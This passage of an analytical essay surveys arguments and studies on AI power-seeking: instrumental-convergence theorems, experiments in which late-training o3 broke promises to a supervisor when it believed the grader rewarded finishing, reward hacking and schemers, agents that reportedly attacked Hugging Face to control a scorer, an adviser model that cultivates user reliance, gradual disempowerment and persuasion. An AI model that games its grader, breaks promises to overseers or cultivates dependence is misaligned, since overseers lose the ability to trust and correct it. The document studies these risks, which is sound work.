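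Thorstad challenges the counting itself. He adds a third door, which leads to what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In every state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that going there is best for most goals. For example, if the agent could settle in 96 places in Dreamland, one behind the left door and three behind the right, and the rewards are independent, then Dreamland is best for 96 percent of goals.

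Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues face an awkward choice. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then we can make AI safe by giving it the option of counting sheep. If they instead say that a sensible agent would see that all sheep-counting is much the same, then the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to whether an agent will go through it. But they relied on that number to argue that agents would avoid being switched off.

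This is a good objection to relying on the count, but it doesn't defeat Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument. Staying on is useful to the purchasing agent because the situations it can then bring about differ in ways that matter to its goal. For example, it can buy seals this week only if it is running. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants clean rivers. However many rooms Dreamland has, they don't help either agent achieve its goal.

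### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates two claims that premise 3 combines: that power would help with a wide range of goals, and that agents with those goals would pursue it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. People also differ in how far they pursue power. Most want to be paid, but few rob banks and very few want to rule the world. Reaching premise 6 requires the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

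Defenders of the argument usually answer that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people didn't intend. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed everything else.

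Training can produce the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such cases depend on the systems being very simple. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave the right reasons. He argues that more capable models understand what people mean.

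Thorstad makes the same point about the theorem's swapped rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rather rob her. It doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man, and listing more crimes he might commit would add more swaps without making him more dangerous. If training shapes an AI system's values even moderately well, we can't infer how likely it was to get a bad goal from the number of bad goals it could have had.

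Thorstad is right that the theorem leaves out training, which largely determines a system's goals. But the conversation with GPT-4o shows only that the model could identify the decent answer, which a con artist could also do. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's ability to tell right from wrong governs what it does when there is something to gain.

Thorstad also sets a demanding standard by asking for an argument whose conclusion is permanent disempowerment. An AI agent that took over a company's payment system would be doing on a small scale what premise 5 describes, even if it had no goals concerning humanity's future.

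### When the tendency would matter

Tarsney thinks the claim about convergence is partly true and wants to find out which part. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 70 percent chance that cheap seals arrive on time and a 30 percent chance that they arrive late. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected value for it, and that we know almost nothing about its goals. We don't favour any outcome in advance, and we rule out only the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything.

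Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose one position than another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some others. Staying switched on is roughly like this, because an agent that is on can still do nothing. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Extra money might have this effect, by making the agent a little more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. Gallow might call these results trivial, but Tarsney answers that they also imply the agent would give something up for such a position, or accept a small risk of something bad for the chance of getting it.

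Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten suppliers, and the purchasing agent must pick one of two contracts. Under the veto contract, it rules out one supplier and gets one of the other nine at random. Under the favourite contract, it names one supplier and gets that one with probability 3/12 and each of the others with probability 1/12. Each supplier is worth either 1 or 0 to the agent.

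| The agent's goal | Value of the veto | Value of the favourite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any supplier will do except one | 1 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | Veto |
| Only one supplier will do | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | 3/12 = 0.25 | Favourite |

To predict which contract an agent will choose, we have to know something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Neither contract gives more power in a sense that would predict the choice without this knowledge.

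The exception is an agent that could get almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. For almost every goal, having such power is better than almost every alternative, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. So Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence would be informative about a future system with a good chance of such power, but much less informative about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky. The purchasing agent is in a world like ours, so its instructions, its training and the factory's payment rules are a better guide to what it will do than any theorem about random goals.

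### Keeping options open and gaining power over people

These theorems are only about power to do things. An agent that keeps three suppliers available instead of signing an exclusivity clause keeps its options open without making anyone worse off. Carlsmith's argument needs power over people, and the step from one kind of power to the other requires separate support. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

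Gallow doubts that the step works even for an agent that values having options. According to Thorstad, Gallow points out that disempowering people could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. For example, a purchasing agent that bankrupted its suppliers would have nobody to buy from. An agent may also prefer to keep its options when a choice comes up without working to make them as secure as possible. Only an agent that did work to make them that secure would have much reason to remove everybody who might one day interfere.

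In some situations, one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so deferential that if any of them suggested another topping, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and none will give way, one friend can have the power to get his choice only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

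So the step is easiest to defend where people and an AI system have different goals that require the same scarce resources. The fifty copies that filled the foundry's order book were only trying to get castings, but they still left a rival pump maker without its supply. Shutdown creates the same kind of conflict. A manager who can stop the agent whenever she likes can remove all its options, and the agent can secure them only by taking that ability away from her. An agent whose goal gave enough weight to obeying her would have no reason to try, so whether an agent resists shutdown depends largely on the goal it acquires in training.

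### What reinforcement learning taught o3

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often assigns the rewards. A model trained on these rewards might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the two tendencies look identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

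Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that either can occur without the other. A program that drives a boat in circles in a video game because this earns points is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking reward, because it has no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a coding test, but refrains because it expects the grader to notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

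To find out which reason a model has, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs. Simply telling it what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. The researchers instead trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is how often the model uses style f, the measure is

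gap = R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Documents that described only one party's wishes had given misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. When the documents set two parties against each other, the model's choice can't be explained this way. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

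They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two preferences were swapped.

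| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. It became honest when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. It sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning that breaking the promise conflicted with what its developers wanted, and broke it anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers, because a model can understand what people want and still do something else for a higher score.

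The result comes from unfinished versions of o3, and safety training might have changed how they behaved. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was a small project for a training course, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. The amount and kind of training probably matter, and training a model to cheat does seem to make a difference. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original and 86 for the trained version. A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds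 that a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Redwood had already judged that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training a model on many kinds of task may encourage reward-seeking, even though it should discourage bad habits that happen to work on only one kind. Suppose developers can run only 10,000 training episodes. If they spread these evenly over 10 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to be rewarded. If they spread them over 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. Working out what the grader will reward can succeed in all 10,000 episodes either way, so variety makes narrow habits less likely to be learned in place of reward-seeking.

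*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on real training runs. Such measurements could show whether variety has the same effect in real models as in the simplified one.

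If it does, reward-seeking could become more common as companies train models on a wider range of work. So could gathering resources, which is also useful in many different tasks. This would be a form of instrumental convergence in which a model wouldn't have to reason from a goal to the usefulness of money or access, because training would have rewarded it for acquiring them across many tasks. Dung counts this kind of learned sensitivity to instrumentally valuable outcomes as the minimum for planning.

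### Whether seeking reward is seeking power

In one respect, the late version of o3 was the opposite of power-seeking. It did what it thought the grader wanted, so whoever controls the grader has a great deal of power over the model. Dahl would have measured that power by how much it changes the probability of an action. Here, a change in o3's belief about the grader changed the probability that it would break a promise by 0.78.

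An agent pursuing a high score has a reason to gain control over whatever determines the score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly seem to have been after the scorer for this reason. This counts as seeking power as a means, even though their aim was apparently only to pass a test.

How far such a system would go depends on its goal. If the purchasing agent's only goal is a good score for today's order, controlling the factory next year is of no use to it. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this point about "fitness-seekers", a broader class of systems that aim to do well in training and evaluations. Their goals are probably more limited in time and resources than those of a schemer, a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling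 reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving models a mild, controlled form of reward-seeking, so that if training goes wrong, it does so in a less dangerous way. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seeking could also lead to human disempowerment, though it describes its analysis as speculative.

The experiments on o3 can't settle this, because they don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means. A model might please its grader to avoid being modified, or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues note that both kinds of model follow the grader while it is there. They would behave differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

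A more direct test would be to offer models power and record which ones take it. Researchers could give copies of the purchasing agent different goals, such as low prices, fast delivery or tidy records. Each copy would come across an unauthorised way to raise its own spending limit. The researchers would vary whether a higher limit helped with the goal, whether the model believed its grader approved, and whether raising the limit would leave anyone else worse off.

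| When the copies raise their limit | What this would support |
|---|---|
| Whenever it helps, whatever the goal, even if they think the grader disapproves | Instrumental convergence |
| Only when they think the grader approves | Reward-seeking, with no further interest in power |
| Even when it is useless to them | A habit from training, like collecting keys that open nothing |
| When it helps and harms nobody, but not when it would stop a manager from overruling them | Thorstad's view that other values keep the pursuit of power in check |

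The last row matters most for Carlsmith's argument. If the copies kept raising their limits as the harm to other people grew, and did so for many different goals, that would directly support premise 5. If they stopped early, a sceptic would still have to show that they would also stop when they could gain much more than a purchasing budget. Researchers could repeat the test on versions from successive stages of training, as they did with o3, to see whether the copies became more or less willing to accept that harm.

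## Whether AI can gain power without seeking it

A factory's AI purchasing agent could gain power without ever changing its own spending limit. The factory might raise the limit, suppliers might schedule their work around the agent's habits, and the human buyers who once did its job might leave. The agent would then affect more people's lives, although neither it nor anyone at the factory intended this. Whether this counts as a gain in power depends partly on whether only agents can have power or social arrangements can have it too, which political theorists have long disputed.

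### Power without anyone powerful

In *Nobody to shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) debate this question using the example of housing in older American cities. Poor and black residents there have trouble finding decent homes. Some landlords discriminate against them, and some suburban officials ban apartment buildings. But industry also moved away, and middle-class white families left for the suburbs, which reduced the cities' tax revenue. Many of these families wanted good public services and low taxes, and no single family could have changed the result by staying.

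Lukes thinks that only agents have power, because we ask who has power partly to find out who is responsible. He doesn't require intention. An official has power over residents if she could have improved their housing and failed to, even if she never noticed the problem. When many families move away, no single family could have made a difference, so Lukes calls the effects structural rather than a result of power.

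Hayward replies that this leaves out too much. In the New Deal era, the US government began insuring mortgages for white families on condition that they bought homes in racially exclusive areas. The officials who designed the policy had power in Lukes's sense. But the policy also gave homeowners a financial interest in keeping their areas exclusive, and the inequality continued for decades after the government stopped discriminating. Laws that let each suburb control its own land and taxes help sustain the inequality, and legislators could change those laws. Hayward counts an unequal constraint as a matter of power if people created it and could remove it, even if nobody is now at fault.

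Lukes worries that blaming "the system" lets powerful people escape responsibility. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But a Michigan sheriff sent food and a rescue team without waiting for a formal request, even though his own governor had pleaded with him to wait. People often disagree about whether an official could have acted differently, and Lukes wants to keep that question open.

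The dialogue takes its title from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his house. The tractor driver tells him that the orders came from the bank, that the bank gets its orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot. Similarly, the supplier with the lathe lost her orders because of a habit that nobody chose.

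*Agency and structure* (2008) argues that talk of agency and talk of structure can describe the same world without contradiction, and that the choice between them reflects what the speaker wants to change and whom they hold responsible. Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, criticizes both Hayward's and Lukes's ideas of structure. The choice between agency and structure affects what we can say about AI systems that are not agents. Lazar and Lukes reserve the word "power" for agents. Hayward would also apply it to an arrangement that constrains people and that nobody controls, and an AI system that isn't an agent can be part of such an arrangement.

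### Recommender systems that don't look like agents

A recommender system chooses what a user sees next on a site such as YouTube. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that such systems can harm people partly because they don't look like agents. He takes as his example a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time, and gives it rough scores on eight properties that researchers associate with agency.

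| Property | Recommender's score | Main role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Very low | Helps people recognise an agent |
| Autonomy | Low to moderate | Helps people recognise an agent |
| Coherence over time | Low to moderate | Helps people recognise an agent |
| Goal-directedness | High | Both |
| Coordination between its parts | High | Makes an agent hard to deal with |
| Learning | Fairly high | Makes an agent hard to deal with |
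| Flexibility | Moderate to high | Makes an agent hard to deal with |
| Reflection on its own goals | Very low | None |

A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path because she recognises at once that it might get in her way, but a row of suggested videos doesn't prompt the same caution. Goal-directedness would be a clue that the system might also affect what she does, but it would show in the pattern of how the system chooses videos, and she sees only the videos.

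The site earns money from advertising, so its developers reward the system for watch time. The system learns which videos keep each person watching. For some people, watching longer conflicts with what Crook calls higher-order goals, which they choose on reflection, such as staying healthy or doing well at work. Because they don't sense that anything is working against those goals, they take no precautions, and a habit forms. Crook calls a system "adversarial" towards someone if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals, even if it has no representation of those goals.

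Some evidence supports parts of this account. Crook cites a 2018 study which found that recommender systems contribute to excessive use of video sites. He admits that his most contentious claim is that people would suffer less harm if they recognised the system as an agent. The evidence for that claim is only suggestive, and comes from studies in which people's reactions to a system depended on how researchers described it. Many people already know that these sites try to hold their attention, yet they keep watching. Crook could answer that by recognition he means an automatic reaction, like the runner's to the dog, rather than a belief. But then the notices he suggests, telling users that they are dealing with a partly agential system, might not help much.

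The recommender pursues watch time rather than power in any general sense. It may change people's habits as a means to increase watch time or as a side effect. It may influence how one person spends an hour each evening, but across all its users it gives the company considerable control over what people watch, even if the company didn't plan which habits would form.

### An adviser that people stop checking

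Suppose the factory takes away the purchasing agent's access to the bank account and lets it only recommend suppliers to a manager, who places the orders. This seems safe, because she can always ignore the advice. Oberman shows mathematically why it may not be. In his model, ε is the fraction of the time that a person follows the advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each message, ε changes as follows:

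εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much the message builds her reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − εₜ makes reliance grow more slowly as it nears its maximum.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a "cultivating" answer, which builds reliance by being more flattering or engaging but is slightly less useful. A cultivating answer gets slightly less approval in that round. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly, so a cultivating answer raises approval in later rounds.

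In his numerical example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 units of approval. If the manager starts with no reliance, it raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units to her approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before. In a session of n rounds, a cultivating message in the first round therefore brings a later gain of

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

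The gain is 0.097 with 15 rounds, which is less than the cost, and 0.102 with 16, which is more. The adviser's best policy is therefore never to cultivate in a session of 15 rounds but to cultivate in a session of 16, although the system and its reward are the same. If the relationship has no end, Oberman's formula implies that the adviser should cultivate until the manager follows it about 47 percent of the time. If each round counted for only 1 percent less than the one before, it should continue until she follows it about 90 percent of the time.

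The main result is that a safety check at launch cannot limit the eventual loss of control unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last. The check may correctly find that the manager ignores most of the AI's advice, but she then ignores less of it as the conversation continues. Checking each message doesn't help either. No message can shift her behaviour by more than her current reliance allows, so each one passes while her reliance keeps rising.

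Oberman measures the manager's power by what she can guarantee whatever the adviser does. Suppose she would always choose a good supplier if left alone. Once she follows the advice 47 percent of the time, she can guarantee a good choice only 53 percent of the time. She loses that power even if the adviser always recommends the supplier she would have chosen, because she could not fully resist if it began recommending others, just as the Roman slave could not resist if his gentle master became cruel.

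Two safeguards help in the model. A cap on the manager's reliance that the conversation cannot change limits how much of this guarantee she can lose, though the adviser may still gain by cultivating her up to the cap. Wiping the memory of the relationship often enough removes the adviser's reason to cultivate her. Neither safeguard reverses earlier effects. If a good supplier has already gone bankrupt because the adviser sent orders to other suppliers, starting a new session won't bring it back.

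An adviser that follows the best policy in this model seeks influence as a means to approval, so it is a small case of instrumental convergence. But reliance can also grow without such a policy. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The model excludes this by assuming that helpful answers build no reliance, which seems its least realistic assumption. It also leaves out changes in what people want, the loss of skills through disuse, and people who use the advice to form a better plan of their own. It models how control could be lost, but its thresholds are not predictions about real users.

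### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of control across a whole society. Their scenario requires no sudden leap in AI ability and no AI system that plots against people. The paper gives two reasons why institutions serve people. People have some direct control over institutions, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to work for them, pay taxes and cooperate.

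Firms might replace workers with AI systems when these become cheaper and better, and competitors that don't would lose business. Workers who are no longer needed would lose their wages and could no longer exert pressure by striking. Governments might come to raise more of their money from automated firms and run their offices with AI, so they would lose less by ignoring citizens. AI systems might also produce more of what people read and watch, which would affect what people want and whether they object. Each change would make the others easier. For example, firms with more money could influence politics, and governments that depend on those firms would have less reason to restrain them.

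This is close to what Hayward means by structural power. The factory's directors could keep their human buyers, but that would do little to change the pump industry. Lukes would look for those who could change it, such as a legislature or large firms acting together, and would call them powerful to the extent that they could.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it developed by itself and society merely received the effects. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, although people have resisted new technologies, formed movements and changed laws. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, not just to what it does.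 Even a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But people resist through strikes, votes and boycotts, and in this scenario these lose their force. Workers have much more leverage while they can still stop production than after the factory has replaced them. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see. Oberman adds that the people who would have to limit AI's influence over society also use AI, so it may influence the limits they set.

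Others accept the process but doubt that it would be a catastrophe. One commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a problem but not an existential threat by itself. Another says that losing power is acceptable if a better and smarter system takes over, and that we should judge the system by its properties and not by who holds power. But people without power could not correct the system if it later got worse, so they would need to be confident in advance that it would stay good.

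### Helping one person at another's expense

A more hopeful reply is that if everyone had a loyal AI assistant that could protect their interests, perhaps nobody would lose influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how a loyal assistant affects someone it isn't helping.

The researchers simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and the assistant could move boxes that stood in the way. One type of assistant learned to increase the user's effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions actually determine what follows. Another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither considered the bystander's interests. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions affected its future less than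 they would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened across 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant that increases the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27% | 96% |

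More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Once an assistant could freeze the bystander, its objective mattered a great deal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

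In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Whether the last case counts as harm depends on the baseline. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box and freed the bystander, but with no assistant the bystander would have been just as stuck. Some of the harm in the table may therefore be a failure to help.

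Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where another assistant had disempowered the bystander. Compared with that assistant, it increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, and with many bystanders somebody would have to decide how much weight each one gets. The simulated bystander also never adapted, whereas a real one could complain or find another route. We can't infer from these percentages how often real assistants would disempower bystanders, but the results show that an assistant's loyalty to one person doesn't protect others, just as the fifty purchasing agents served the factory well while leaving its rival without castings.

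### Measuring power over opinion

Whether people would resist losing influence depends partly on their beliefs, which AI systems can also change. Researchers can measure this power more directly than most other kinds by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot or not, then comparing their opinions. The difference between the groups is like Dahl's measure, but it compares positions on an opinion scale instead of probabilities.

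Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These increases are relative, so if a chatbot had moved the average opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 percent increase would raise that to about 15 points. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect.

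The methods worked by making better use of the models' ability to find and deploy information quickly. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Because the researchers were trying to make the models persuasive, the results mainly show how much power over opinion a developer or political campaign could obtain, and are weaker evidence about power that nobody seeks. But developers train and instruct all their models, and if persuasive answers win more approval from users, a company could make its chatbot more persuasive without meaning to.

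*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) added a comparison with human persuasion. On immigration, some participants talked to one of four chatbots, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing the same side, and a third group watched something unrelated. This design is better for comparing a chatbot with a short campaign video than with a person, because the conversations could last more than eight minutes and the chatbot could answer objections. A fairer comparison with a person would give the human advocate the same amount of time and let her reply.

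### Building capability without agency

If agency is what makes capable AI dangerous, developers could try to leave it out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" meant to explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part would generate theories to explain what the system observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The paper suggests using the system for research and as a guardrail that would estimate whether an AI agent's next action was likely to cause harm and block the action if so.

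Oberman's model, which came later, bears directly on the Scientist AI design because it concerns systems that can only answer questions. A Scientist AI would have no reason to encourage reliance, because its training would reward accurate probabilities rather than approval. A flattering answer that was slightly less accurate would score lower. For the same reason, a Scientist AI should lack the persuasive power that came with lower accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' work.

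People could still come to rely more on a Scientist AI because its answers are good. Suppose a factory manager asks it how likely each supplier is to deliver on time. If it is nearly always right, she will stop checking its answers sooner than she would with a worse adviser. Her own skill at judging suppliers may fade, even though the system doesn't aim for that.

Accurate forecasts can change what happens. Suppose forty pump manufacturers ask an AI system whether the foundry they buy from will survive the year. If the system predicts that it will probably fail, they take their orders elsewhere and it fails. If the system predicts that it will probably survive, they stay and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so rewarding accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives, even though the foundry's future depends on which it is. Developers could have the system forecast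 what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system would then not have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, but the manufacturers would still act on what they read.

The Scientist AI proposal would prevent the harm from recommender systems only if companies used the AI as intended. A Scientist AI would not have the goal of keeping anyone awake, but a site could ask it which video would keep a particular viewer watching longest, and have an ordinary program show her that video. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue watch time as the original recommender did. Whether the result is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, because the combined system can be an agent even if the predictor alone is not.

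Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the three for the proposal to stop. An AI that only answers questions could still replace analysts, advisers and many officials, so institutions would need people less. People might lose power more slowly, because somebody would still have to act on the answers. But firms that connected the system to tools and let it act would often be faster and cheaper, so competition would push others to do the same.

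Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail would help with actions that are harmful in themselves, such as breaking into another company's computers. It would help less with changes that are harmful only in combination. If the factory's AI agent proposed replacing one human buyer, the guardrail could correctly estimate that this would do little harm to society, and the same estimate could be correct for the next buyer and for every other firm. To prevent the combined harm, the guardrail's operators would have to ask it about all these decisions together, and someone would need the authority to stop firms that were each doing something harmless.

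## AI systems as economic actors

When firms replace human buyers with AI agents, more trade takes place between software systems. It isn't obvious whether those systems are economic actors in their own right. A stockbroker who buys shares for a client acts for a principal, who takes the profit or loss, but she acts on her own account when she invests her own savings. So far, AI systems have nearly always traded for a principal, even when they made every decision.

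### Four tests of economic independence

An AI system that acted economically on its own behalf would control money, choose its own goals, bear its own losses and be able to keep operating without a subsidy. An actor can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A fund manager controls millions, but most of the money she loses belongs to other people. A teenager chooses how to spend her allowance but depends on her parents to provide it.

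The purchasing agent partly passes the first test. It can send €50,000 from the factory's account without asking anyone, but the factory can lower the limit or close the account at any time. It fails the second test because the factory told it to buy cheaply, and it chooses only the suppliers and tactics. Its habit of dropping suppliers who answer slowly is harder to classify, since nobody chose it. The habit would count as an end only if the agent adapted when it stopped working, for example by looking for other ways to get fast replies.

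If the agent overpays by €10,000, the factory bears the whole loss. The factory might replace the software, as it might fire a human purchasing officer, but the software has no wages to lose. The factory also pays for the computing the agent runs on, so the agent would soon stop buying if the factory stopped paying.

At work, a human purchasing officer, like an AI purchasing agent, spends her employer's money on her employer's ends, and her employer bears the loss. She is an economic actor in her own right because she also has a salary, which she can spend or save as she likes. The AI agent could become a far better negotiator than she is and still have no money of its own to use this way.

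### A shop in an office fridge

The best-known attempt to have an AI system run a business began in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions saying that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon's staff did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

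The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its biggest loss came from metal cubes that it bought in quantity and priced below cost. It also gave employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

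Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December on a second phase, which used the newer Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got software for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

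Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

People still made the most important decisions. Claudius could collect money but had no way to pay, so a person checked every purchase. When the two agents were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When another employee persuaded Claudius to announce a man named Mihir as the new chief executive, the organisers had to reinstate Cash. A trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom went worse. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine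 and a live fish before going broke. Reporters also persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The word "bankrupt" in Claudius's instructions described a rule of the exercise. A shopkeeper who goes bankrupt may lose her house, but Claudius had nothing a creditor could take.

### What newer models earn in simulation

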